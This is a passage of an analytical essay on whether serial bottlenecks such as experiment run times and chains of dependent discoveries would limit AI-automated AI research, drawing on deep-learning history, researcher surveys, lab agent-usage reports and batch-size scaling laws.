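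The second premise is harder to judge. Researchers can't work out every possible path through a long chain of experiments in advance, as with the boxes. If each experiment had ten possible outcomes and each outcome called for a different next experiment, ten experiments would give ten billion paths. In that respect research looks more like repeated squaring. But a researcher can often choose the next experiment from a rough answer, or skip a test whose result seems obvious, while one wrong digit in a squaring ruins every later step. A better theory of why training methods work could let researchers skip many more experiments, just as knowing the two primes lets someone skip most of the squarings in the puzzle.

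The second theorem of Liu and colleagues shows that accepting rough answers does not always help. But that theorem, like P-completeness in general, concerns the worst case. It shows that any fast parallel method would fail on some circuits, though Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it might still handle most of the cases that come up in practice. Nobody has shown whether the problems in AI research are among the hard cases.

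The third premise seems the weakest. A circuit has one correct output, but a laboratory that wants a better model can usually accept any of several methods of producing one. If one line of research needs twenty experiments in a row, another may need five. The goal can change too. Liu and colleagues give the example of prime numbers. There is a fast way to tell whether a number is prime, but nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to factor a large number. Someone who only needs to know whether a number is prime does not have to factor it. Still, several routes to a better model may share a slow step, such as a large training run to confirm that the method works.

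So the argument does not establish its conclusion, but the distinction between work and depth still applies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a research programme consists of 1,000 one-week experiments and thinking takes no time. Brent's bound then gives the longest the programme should take if the laboratory schedules it well.

| Experiments at once | If the longest chain is 20 experiments | If the longest chain is 200 experiments |
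|---|---|---|
| 10 | 120 weeks | 300 weeks |
| 100 | 30 weeks | 210 weeks |
| 1,000 | 21 weeks | 201 weeks |
| No limit | 20 weeks | 200 weeks |

The first term of the bound, W/p, is the compute bottleneck, and the second, D, is the serial bottleneck. Running 100 experiments at once instead of 10 makes the programme four times as fast if the longest chain is 20 experiments long, but less than one and a half times as fast if it is 200. The serial fraction in Amdahl's law is 2 percent in the first case and 20 percent in the second. Halving the length of every experiment would halve every figure in the table, much as faster squarings shortened the wait for Rivest's puzzle.

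How far waiting would limit automated research therefore depends on the length of the longest chain of dependent discoveries. Complexity theory can't supply that length, because P ≠ NC concerns how time grows as problems get larger and would be equally consistent with a chain of 20 or 200. An estimate has to come from evidence about how discoveries in AI have depended on one another.

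## How long the chains of dependent discoveries in deep learning have been

The history of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, gives some evidence about how long chains of dependent discoveries can be. One can draw this history as a graph, with an arrow from each advance to the later ones that needed it. The path below runs from 1986 to the coding agents of 2025. Its links are a matter of judgement, and another historian might pick somewhat different ones.

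### From backpropagation to the transformer

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train networks with several layers. The method works backwards from a network's error to find how each parameter should change. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that led most of the field to adopt deep learning, came 26 years later.

Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, attributes the delay to two things from outside AI, data and hardware. Fei-Fei Li began ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, in 2006 and completed it in 2009. Nvidia did not release CUDA, which made its graphics chips (GPUs) much easier to program for work other than graphics, until 2007. More thought about neural networks would not have produced either. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural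 Networks* that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". Ideas also helped. A simpler formula for each artificial neuron's output made a small test network learn six times faster, and the three researchers could not have experimented with such large networks without it.

Residual networks came three years later. By then, better starting values for the parameters and a way of rescaling the signals between layers had made it possible to train networks with dozens of layers, which exposed a new problem. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) showed that a 34-layer network did worse than an 18-layer one, even on the images it had trained on. They added shortcuts that carry a signal around a few layers at a time, so that those layers only have to learn a correction to it. The 34-layer network's error rate fell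 from 28.5 to 25.0 percent. Researchers could hardly have seen the problem before the earlier fixes worked, so this link in the chain depended on experimental results. The remedy depended less on those results, since shortcuts were an old device and another group proposed a version of them at about the same time.

Attention came from work on machine translation and did not need residual networks. The first neural translators encoded each sentence as a fixed-length list of numbers, and tests in 2014 showed that they did badly on long sentences. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) let the network draw on whichever source words mattered for the next word of the translation. This raised the score from 17.8 to 26.8 on a standard 100-point scale. This step took months, which researchers spent finding out where the previous design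 failed.

The transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced in June 2017, combined attention with residual connections and dropped the word-by-word processing of earlier language networks. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) explains that the older networks needed more sequential operations for longer texts, while a transformer can process all the words of a training text at once. Attention and residual connections were both public by December 2015, and the final training run was short. Much of the eighteen-month delay was therefore probably because nobody had yet put them together, and faster or more numerous researchers could have shortened it.

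### From the transformer to agents

GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, needed the transformer, far more chips and far more text. OpenAI had trained two smaller versions in 2018 and 2019, and the success of each was a reason to pay for the next. So the time between the transformer and GPT-3 was spent mostly on hardware and increasingly large experiments. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever, a co-author of AlexNet, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling.

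The next link is training from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. OpenAI applied it to GPT-3 to make InstructGPT, released in 2022. Researchers had published the core method about five years earlier, in 2017, using simulated robots and video games. Most of the delay was spent waiting for a language model good enough to benefit from the method and for people to make the comparisons.

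Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Such training builds on successful attempts, so it needed a model that could already solve at least a few hard problems. It's unclear how much of the two-year gap was spent reaching that level and how much was spent finding a training method that worked. The coding agents of 2025 needed models that could notice and correct their own mistakes over a long task. They also needed data, in the form of simulated workplaces and programming tasks to practise on. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* includes these environments in the data-related costs on which OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars.

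### Adding up the training runs

The table adds up the lengths of the decisive training runs from AlexNet onwards, which should account for a large part of this history if waiting for experiments took up most of it. He and colleagues gave the length of their 2015 runs in updates rather than days, so the table uses the three weeks that *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) reported for a deeper successor. OpenAI has not published durations for its later runs, so the table uses an estimate of 120 days for each of the last four links, the top of the three-to-four-month range that outsiders usually give for today's largest runs.

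| Advance | Year | Days | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 6 | reported, on two GPUs |
| Attention | 2014 | 10.5 | reported, for the longest run |
| Residual networks | 2015 | 21 | reported for a successor, on eight GPUs |
| Transformer | 2017 | 3.5 | reported for the larger version, on eight GPUs |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 120 | assumed |
| Human feedback | 2022 | 120 | assumed |
| Reasoning models | 2024 | 120 | assumed |
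| Coding agents | 2025 | 120 | assumed |
| Total | | 521 | |

The assumed figures are probably too high. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2.788 million GPU-hours to train its V3 model, or about 57 days on its 2,048 chips. The reinforcement learning that turned V3 into DeepSeek's first reasoning model took only about eight more days.

The decisive runs took up 11 percent of the thirteen years (about 4,750 days) between AlexNet and the coding agents. For the first four advances, from AlexNet to the transformer, the share is about 2 percent. An optimist can treat the 11 percent as a serial fraction. If everything else had taken no time, the same history would have lasted 17 months, a ninefold speedup.

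A sceptic would answer that each advance takes more than one training run. AlexNet's final run took less than a week, but Hsu reports that Alex Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network on one computer. The final network needed both of the computer's GPUs, so he could do only one full-size run at a time, and about 66 of them would have filled the year. The table also leaves out other groups' failures, the smaller runs that settled the design of each large one, and anything unreported. If each of the eight links required a year of consecutive runs, those runs would take up eight of the thirteen years, and the greatest possible speedup would be only 1.6 times.

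That figure is probably too pessimistic, because some of Krizhevsky's waiting came from a shortage of chips. With sixty such computers, he could have tried sixty settings in the same week, and he would have had to wait only when an adjustment built on an earlier result. The true serial time lies somewhere between the two estimates, but the published record doesn't include the exact figure.

Both estimates also treat the wait for hardware and data as time that faster researchers could have removed. This matters little for an advance that runs on existing chips. But if the next advance needs much larger data centres, as GPT-3 did, faster AI researchers would have to wait for somebody to build them.

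### Ten short chains or one long one

The total also depends on the shape of the dependency graph. Suppose a field needs 100 results, and each takes a one-week experiment. The results could form ten separate chains of ten or a single chain of 100.

| Experiments at once | Weeks for ten chains of 10 | Weeks for one chain of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 |

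A chain of 100 dependent experiments takes the same amount of work as ten separate chains of ten, but it is ten times as deep. A laboratory that can run only one experiment at a time, each taking a week, needs 100 weeks in either case. Someone reading its publications in order of date could easily mistake the ten short chains for one long one. The list of advances from AlexNet to agents also makes separate chains look like one. Attention falls between AlexNet and residual networks by date, but it belongs to a separate branch that joined theirs only in the transformer.

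The ten chains might also be alternative routes to the same goal. If only one works and nobody can tell which until that chain is finished, a laboratory that tries them one at a time will need 55 weeks on average, while one that tries all ten at once will need ten. Deep learning has had some such alternatives. The year before AlexNet, a Swiss laboratory won four image-recognition contests with DanNet, a similar network that also ran on GPUs. If the Toronto group that built AlexNet had failed, somebody else would probably have reached the same result fairly soon.

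Some experimental evidence also suggests that people could have worked on data and training recipes side by side. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using every combination of each year's published recipe and each year's public text collection from 2019 to 2025. By 2025 better data had cut the computing needed for a given score twelvefold, and better recipes had cut it 3.7-fold. Adding the two effects together explained 88 percent of the variation in scores, so the gains from one rarely relied on the other. The experiment can't show how much each improvement in data depended on the previous one, because it compares finished datasets and recipes.

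Improvements can also overlap. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured the gains from several well-known changes to language models one at a time. Multiplied together, these gains would make training 21.7 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the type of language network that came before the transformer, but the actual combined gain was 7.9 times. Some of the changes evidently had some of the same effect, so a field that missed one of them would have lost less than the gain measured for that change alone suggests.

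### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some methods may help large models much more than small ones. If a method's value shows only in a large model, researchers can't confirm it until they have the chips and have finished the training run, however well they reason.

Gundlach and colleagues found evidence that the biggest gains in training efficiency depended on scale. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that better methods made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested what methods they could on small models and used published estimates for the rest, but could account for less than a hundredfold gain. They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute.

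The trends that Gundlach and colleagues measured imply a total gain of about 3,360-fold when extended to the largest training runs of 2023. The change from LSTMs to early transformers contributes a factor of 352, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of text contributes 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6. The first two make up 88 percent of the progress, counted in doublings. They conclude that limits on computing would make such methods harder to discover as well as less useful.

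The size of these gains is uncertain. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments each used fewer than 10^17 arithmetic operations, while the estimates extend to 10^23. The study also included no experiments on data quality, which may explain much of the same progress.

Even if the figures are right, they don't show that researchers had to wait for large runs to find these methods. In the same experiments, a modern transformer was already about six times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 operations, and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. The larger of the original 2017 transformers used about 2.3 × 10^19. So a researcher who had thought of the transformer could have seen both its advantage and the growth of that advantage in runs hundreds of times smaller than the one that made it famous. (The modern version includes later refinements, so the gap would have been narrower in 2017.)

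The rule for dividing compute between model size and training text is a more mixed case. OpenAI published a version in 2020 that called for too little text, and Google's DeepMind corrected it in 2022. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later work traced the mistake partly to the small size of OpenAI's test models, but also to parameters left out of OpenAI's count and an unsuitable schedule for the start of training. Closer analysis could probably have caught the last two errors without a larger model.

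Other methods would be easier to miss. Sanderson and colleagues tested several that they expected to help mainly at large scale. These made their smaller models worse and matched the standard design only as the models grew. A laboratory that screens its ideas on small models would tend to discard such methods, though nobody knows how many good ones have been lost this way.

The pattern might also change if compute stopped growing. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) accept that algorithmic progress has historically depended on ever larger training runs. But they suggest this may partly be because researchers had good reason to favour methods that suited large runs while compute was growing quickly. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers might find more methods that work well in small runs. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the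 preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is a little evidence that progress does not always need larger runs.

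## How much of AI researchers' time is spent waiting for experiments

We can't tell from the published history of deep learning how long researchers waited between advances, but people who do the work today know more. Several groups have interviewed or surveyed them, and OpenAI has published figures from its own records. These sources are evidence about three different quantities that people often conflate: the share of a researcher's day spent idle, the share of a project's calendar time when only a run is under way, and the share of the field's progress that has to wait for runs.

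### A busy researcher with three waiting projects

Suppose a researcher has three projects, A, B and C, and each alternates a day of coding and analysis with a two-day run. The researcher works on A on the first day, B on the second and C on the third. By the fourth day A's run has finished, and the cycle repeats. The researcher is never idle, but for two days out of three the only thing happening on any given project is a run.

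Suppose a researcher rotates among three projects, each of which needs a day of work followed by a two-day run, and so is never idle. If the researcher could think 50 times faster, the day of work would take 0.02 days. Each project's cycle would fall from 3 days to 2.02, so each project would move about one and a half times as fast. The researcher would then be idle 97 percent of the time, although the runs would be no longer than before. A survey of idle time before the speedup would not have revealed this limit, because the researcher never had to wait.

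The fast researcher would need 101 projects to be fully busy again. The laboratory would then complete 50 times as many cycles per day, but it would need chips for 100 runs at once instead of two. Each cycle would still take 2.02 days.

The share for the whole field can be different again. Suppose project A takes 30 days, 20 of them spent on runs, and its result then goes into a 90-day training run for the next large model. Getting from the start of the project to the better model takes 120 days, 110 of them spent on runs. Under Amdahl's law, these shares imply very different limits on what faster thinking could achieve.

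| What somebody measures | Share spent waiting for runs | Greatest speedup from faster thinking |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher's day | 0% | no limit |
| Project A | 67% | 1.5 |
| The path from project A to a better model | 92% | 1.09 |

The share of time the field as a whole spends waiting could also be much lower than a typical project's. Some improvements, such as better instructions for an existing model, need no large run. A project can also wait months without delaying anyone else if no other work depends on its result.

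### What researchers told interviewers

*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), a study for Epoch AI, reports on hour-long interviews with eight researchers and engineers, four of whom had worked on large language models at leading laboratories or on leading open-source models. All eight described engineering and debugging as important and time-consuming. Six stressed the importance of planning and forming hypotheses, but their descriptions suggested that this takes little dedicated time. Only two described running experiments as a separate task, and it was a substantial one for both. One of them carefully tracked training jobs in a spreadsheet. The people who worked on small experiments barely mentioned running them.

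These answers describe work, so a researcher who starts a run and turns to something else has little reason to mention the run. Short waits can also be counted as part of other tasks. One participant expected a fairly complex method to need about five rounds of debugging, and each round would normally include running the code again. Owen suggested measuring the time spent on each research task as a natural next step. One participant warned that hours alone could mislead, because automating a task might affect progress much more or much less than the hours it used to take would suggest.

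The five interviews that Kokotajlo and Lifland drew on for *AI 2027* come closer to measuring the limit. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes the interviews, which took place in March 2024. Each researcher chose a real project that had lasted at least a month and estimated how long it would have taken with 30 copies of every colleague, each thinking 30 times as fast. Most said the main constraint was the running time of experiments.

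The third column below shows how long the project would still have taken, as a share of its original length. Unavoidable waiting can't have taken up more than that share.

| Researcher | Speedup of own project | Time left | Time to make ten years' progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 67% | 4 to 5 years |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 10–50% | not given; 5 years' progress in 18 months |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly far more | 9–13% | not given; 60 years' progress in 3 years |
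| 4 | 10 times | 10% | 3 to 4 years |
| 5 | not given | | 1 to 2 years |

The range is wide partly because the researchers disagreed about how much the experiments would improve. Researcher 1 thought eliminating every bug would make the experimental part of a project 30 percent faster, and researcher 5 put the gain at 5 percent. Researchers 3 and 4 both expected the experimental part to be two to five times as fast. So runs may originally have taken up much more of researcher 4's project than the 10 percent that was left, with better experiments removing most of that time.

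Researcher 4 also gave different answers for a project and for the field. They expected a tenfold speedup for the project and for the next three years of progress, but only about a threefold speedup for ten years of progress. Researcher 5 instead expected a larger speedup over the longer period, with three years of progress going three times as fast and ten years of progress going five to ten times as fast.

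The interviews don't clearly distinguish waiting for experiments to finish from a shortage of chips. Forethought describes the main constraint sometimes as compute and sometimes as the time experiments take. One researcher said a backlog of experiments was already waiting to run, which suggests a shortage of chips. The five interviewees came from the interviewers' professional networks, and Forethought considers them most representative of people who expect fairly quick progress.

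Their answers may also be out of date. In 2024, researchers said that small experiments were usually limited by the time it took to write the code. If an agent now writes that code in minutes, running the experiment takes up a larger share of the project's time, even if the run takes as long as it did then.

### How much of the work is coding

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out how much more research each person at Anthropic was producing, given the eightfold rise in the code they merged. The answer depends on how much of a researcher's time used to go to coding. Kwa's simplest model treats research output as a product of code and all other work:

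output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time spent coding before AI. If the amount of code rises M-fold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of M^β. For example, if M is 8 and β is one half, output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

Kwa describes the estimate of one half as roughly the median of what people considered reasonable when asked, and says it is quite uncertain. A β of 30 percent would give an uplift of 1.9, and a β of 70 percent would give 4.3.

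Kwa then allowed for different degrees of substitution between code and other work. If g is how many times faster a researcher codes per hour, and researchers divide their time as well as they can, the uplift is:

uplift = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily more code can make up for less of everything else. When σ is zero, code and everything else are needed in fixed proportions, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with everything except coding as the serial fraction. In the table, β is one half, and the last column shows the formula's result when coding takes no time.

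| σ | Coding speedup per hour that eightfold code implies | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift | Limit with instant coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | impossible | | | 2 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 12.5 | 32% | 2.80 | 10 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 | none |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 | none |

Kwa emphasises that the uplift changes little from row to row. The last column, which ranges from 2 to infinity, matters more for the serial limit. Two laboratories could have almost the same uplift today but differ greatly in how much more they could gain.

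The first row is impossible. If every piece of research needed a fixed amount of code, a researcher whose code took no time could spend the whole day on the other half of the job, which would double the amount of research and code but could not increase it eightfold. Kwa concludes that σ is probably at least 0.5, because a lower value would mean that coding had become more than 23 times faster.

Anthropic's eightfold increase in code looks like evidence against a strict Amdahl limit, but only if a line of code is worth as much as before. In an earlier METR trial, ten developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. If Anthropic's code is wordier by the same 1.83 times, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4. The uplift is then only about 1.8 to 2.1 in a version of the model where AI helps less with high-stakes code. Researchers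 may also be writing code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Allowing for all this, Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

Here σ describes whether more code can replace other things that researchers do, such as thinking and writing, not whether it can replace the result of an unfinished training run. We would therefore learn little about waiting even from a perfect measurement of σ. Kwa's model has no separate entry for waiting and counts experiments as part of the non-coding half.

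The same gap remains when Kwa estimates the speedup for the whole company instead of the individual. Using a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, Kwa calculates the company's speedup by multiplying the uplift to the power 0.55 by the growth in compute to the power 0.45. With unchanged compute, an uplift of 2.83 makes the company's research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling its pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. This helps explain why Anthropic could say in April that its overall speedup from AI was well short of twofold. But the rule includes the amount of compute and not how long each run takes, so under it, fast enough researchers could in principle speed up progress without limit.

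### What OpenAI measures

The most detailed internal figures are in OpenAI's September 2026 report, *The view inside OpenAI*. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of one agent running) for every human workday. Before June, the ratio had been below one. OpenAI also found that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, even though the company had paused some training that summer.

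The 3.1 agent-workdays mostly measure parallel labour, and an agent that watches a training run for eight hours may do only a few minutes of thinking. The number of experiments per person measures throughput, not how long each experiment takes. OpenAI points out that its available compute also grew significantly, so the increase may be due as much to compute as to agents.

To see what the agents were doing, OpenAI sorted their output using the taxonomy of research work from Epoch AI, which has six phases:

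1. Decide what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
2. Design research ideas and engineering specifications.
3. Build code and datasets.
4. Run training, evaluations, hardware and the service that users reach.
5. Analyze experiments, models and outside work.
6. Communicate findings, feedback and decisions.

Epoch AI borrowed the approach from O\*NET, a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American occupations. O\*NET's entries for computer researchers were too broad to be useful here. Epoch AI used its own judgement to rate each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task from start to finish with little or no human help.

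At OpenAI, research and infrastructure code made up the largest share of agents' tokens in January 2026. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, while high-level planning remained a minimal share. Token counts measure how much agents write in each phase, not how long the phase lasts. The taxonomy also covers only active work, so a five-day run that needs an hour of attention would appear as an hour's work under "Run", and the other 119 hours would not appear.

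Agents save researchers some of the time they used to spend waiting for other people. OpenAI reports that attendance fell during 2026 at the office hours several teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and that one team stopped holding them. But agents also have to wait for people. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half of those that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention, and an agent that needs an answer at midnight may not get it until morning.

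OpenAI's November report, *The jagged frontier*, includes a section on where researchers spend their time. OpenAI measured contributions to each research area in workweeks, and contributions to safety and alignment rose 77 percent between January and September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI calls the measure a proxy for where people directed their effort, not a full count of time worked. It can show that people moved between subjects, but not how long their projects waited for results.

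The same report estimates how often agents finish a task without human help.

| Task | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human effort | 23% in March | 46% in October |
| Four to eight hours of human effort | 13% in March | 35% in October |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | | 79%, August to October |
| Writing code to run and serve models | | 25%, August to October |

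OpenAI cautioned that the rise may partly reflect changes in what researchers hand over, not only a gain in ability. The hours are also estimates of human effort. Checking a week-long run now and then might count as a three-hour task. An agent that does it well saves a person three hours, but the run still takes a week if nothing goes wrong.

OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute or 40 percent of its headcount, EconoTimes reports. Researchers therefore seem to value a given percentage of compute somewhat more than the same percentage of colleagues. This suggests that compute is scarce, but it doesn't show whether a team with 30 percent less of it would run fewer experiments or run the same number more slowly.

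### What people leave out when they report a speedup

Self-reports can also overstate how much AI speeds people up, because people are likely to think of the tasks they use it for and forget those that take as long as before. Suppose AI makes half of a person's weekly work ten times faster and leaves the other half unchanged. The whole week's work then goes about 1.8 times faster, but the person might answer "ten times" because that was the speedup on every task where they noticed a difference. Waiting for experiments to run is especially easy to forget because people usually do something else in the meantime.

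The median respondent to Anthropic's March survey said AI had raised their output about fourfold. Output can rise because people do different work as well as because they finish the same work faster. If the whole gain came from finishing the same work in a quarter of the time, then meetings, reviews, waiting for experiments and everything else that AI had not sped up could have taken at most a quarter of their time before AI. That seems low for people who train large models.

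A May survey of technical workers by METR (2026) tried to avoid confusing speed with value by asking how much more value people created with AI, not how much longer their tasks would have taken without it. METR gives the example of an interactive dashboard for a researcher's data, which AI may build many times faster than a person could but which the project hardly needs.

Timing people directly is also becoming harder. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced developers took about 19 percent longer on tasks where they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, each randomly assigned to be done with or without AI (METR 2026). Developers from the first trial now took 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less, but both uncertainty ranges included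 no effect. METR considers the results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

Some developers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something unrelated while an agent was busy with it. They were in the same position as the researcher with three projects, except that they were waiting for agents instead of training runs. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 10 percent of users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex manage at least three agents at once at some point each week. Diaries of how people spend their hours are therefore becoming less informative about how long any one piece of work takes.

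### Records that would measure the waiting

None of these interviews, surveys and internal reports gives the share of a project's calendar time that runs take up, or the share of the field's progress that depends on runs. A laboratory could measure the first share by recording when somebody submitted each run, when it started, when it finished, and when somebody acted on the result. The software that allocates a laboratory's chips normally records the first three already.

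Suppose a researcher submits a run at 6 p.m. on Monday. It starts at 6 a.m. on Tuesday and finishes at 6 p.m. on Wednesday, and the researcher uses the result to choose the next experiment at 10 a.m. on Thursday.

| Interval | Hours | Share | What would shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted to started | 12 | 19% | more chips |
| Started to finished | 36 | 56% | a shorter or faster run |
| Finished to acted on | 16 | 25% | a researcher who is faster or never sleeps |

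The researcher would probably describe all 64 hours as waiting for the experiment. An AI researcher who acted on the result at once would cut the total to 48 hours, and having chips free from the start would cut it further to 36. Only those 36 hours are a serial bottleneck, and more chips could shorten even that, so the record should also show how many chips the run used.

The log would also need to record whether other useful work on the same project continued during the run, since those hours would not be pure waiting, and which earlier result, if any, the run depended on. An analyst could then trace the chain of results behind a finished model and add up the time taken by the runs on the critical path. This would give an estimate for one laboratory's progress, and combining logs from several laboratories would come closer to an estimate for the field.

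The hardest time to record would be when someone acted on a result. A successful test usually leads to another run, but a failed one may lead only to a decision to drop the idea, which the software does not record. It is also hard to judge whether the next step depended on the result, because a researcher may wait out of caution and then do what they had planned anyway. Agents could make both easier to record, since their saved sessions often include the reason for starting a run. Epoch AI has proposed sorting laboratories' internal usage logs by task, with "deciding what experiment to run next" as one of the categories. Matching the agents' sessions to the times of the runs would show how often that decision had to wait for a result.

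## Why a large training run takes weeks

More chips can shorten a training run only up to a point, because training is a chain of updates, each of which starts from the parameters that the last one produced. The length of a run is therefore:

duration = number of updates × time per update

Suppose a laboratory trains a model on 15 trillion tokens, with 16 million tokens in each update. The run needs about 940,000 updates. At five seconds each, they take 54 days, not counting interruptions. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1-405B, which was roughly this size, took 89 days, according to Epoch AI.

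*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports two smaller runs in which the number of updates and the time per update moved in opposite directions. A model with 1.7 billion parameters needed 50,863 updates of 0.70 seconds each on 80 chips, which took 9.9 hours. A model with 3 billion parameters was trained on five times as much text in batches of the same size, so it needed five times as many updates. Each update took only 0.56 seconds because the run used 160 chips, which more than offset the larger model size. The run still took four times as long because of the additional updates.

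### Fewer updates from larger batches

Each batch gives an estimate of how the parameters should change. An estimate from a small batch is noisy, so the model can safely take only a small step. Doubling a small batch improves the estimate enough to allow a step about twice as large, so the model reaches the same quality in half as many updates. The total amount of text stays the same, and extra chips can process the larger batches in the same time. Once the estimate is accurate, however, making the batch even larger improves it little.

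In 2018 Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found a formula for this turning point. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, put it in this form:

D = D_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

Here D is the number of tokens a model needs to reach a given quality with batches of B tokens, and D_min is the smallest number that could be enough. B_crit is the critical batch size. Dividing both sides by B gives the number of updates, S:

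S = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

S_min, which equals D_min/B_crit, is the smallest number of updates that could reach that quality, however large the batches.

| Batch size ÷ critical batch size | Text and compute ÷ minimum | Updates ÷ minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.1 |

Raising the batch from a tenth of the critical size to the critical size cuts the number of updates by a factor of 5.5 and requires 1.8 times as much compute. Another tenfold increase multiplies the compute by a further 5.5 but cuts the number of updates by less than half. Either increase shortens the run only if the laboratory has enough chips to process the larger batches as quickly as the smaller ones.

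Bergsma and colleagues trained hundreds of models and found that the critical batch size rises roughly as the square root of the number of training tokens and does not depend on model size. A laboratory that trains on 100 times as much text can therefore use batches about ten times as large, but it still needs about ten times as many updates. The run will take about ten times as long unless the laboratory makes each update faster.

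Hanlin Zhang and colleagues had earlier measured almost the same growth rate with a different training method. They defined the critical batch as the one at which a run needs 20 percent more text than the minimum, and found it to be 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens for a run on D tokens. For 15 trillion tokens, this gives about 36 million, more than twice the batch in the 54-day example. If the laboratory had more than twice as many chips, it could then roughly halve the number of updates by using about 10 percent more text. But they fitted the formula to a model with only 302 million parameters, and it may not hold for a run so much larger.

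McCandlish's formula also has a known fault. It implies that the smallest possible batch makes the best use of text, whereas in practice very small batches give worse results. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, instead predicts a model's final error, or loss, as a sum:

loss = E + a/N^α + b/M^β + c/K^γ

N is the number of parameters, M is the batch size in tokens, K is the number of updates, and the other letters are constants fitted to real runs. The last term shrinks only when K grows, so if a run has too few updates, its loss stays above a certain level even with enormous batches.

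Published formulas disagree about the best batch size for a large run. For a run on 15 trillion tokens, Schaipp's law and an earlier law fitted to the same collection of runs both give about 19 million tokens per batch, while a law from DeepSeek gives about 100 million. The run would need about 790,000 sequential updates with the smaller batch and about 150,000 with the larger one, a roughly fivefold difference.

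A laboratory can also save updates by increasing the batch size during the run. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) explains that the model is so poor early in training that even a small batch clearly shows how to improve it. The project doubled its batch size three times, from about 262,000 tokens to 2.1 million. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured how the critical batch size changes over a run and enlarged the batch as it grew. They trained a model with a billion parameters to a slightly better loss than the original run, with 43 percent fewer updates.

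Better algorithms can raise the critical batch size. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), a newer update rule called Muon allows larger batches than the widely used AdamW. Training a smaller model on more text can also shorten a run, because each update is quicker and the extra text raises the critical batch size. When Bergsma and colleagues used large batches, models with 266 million parameters and 80 tokens of text per parameter needed less compute and time than models with 610 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter. Faster researchers could therefore shorten future training runs by finding better methods.

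### Faster updates from more chips

The other way to shorten a run is to divide each update among more chips. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes four ways to do this. Each chip can take part of the batch, part of the arithmetic within a layer, or different layers. If the model contains separate "expert" networks that handle different tokens, each chip can also take different experts. All four methods require chips to exchange results, and as each chip's share of the arithmetic shrinks, the exchange takes up more of the time.

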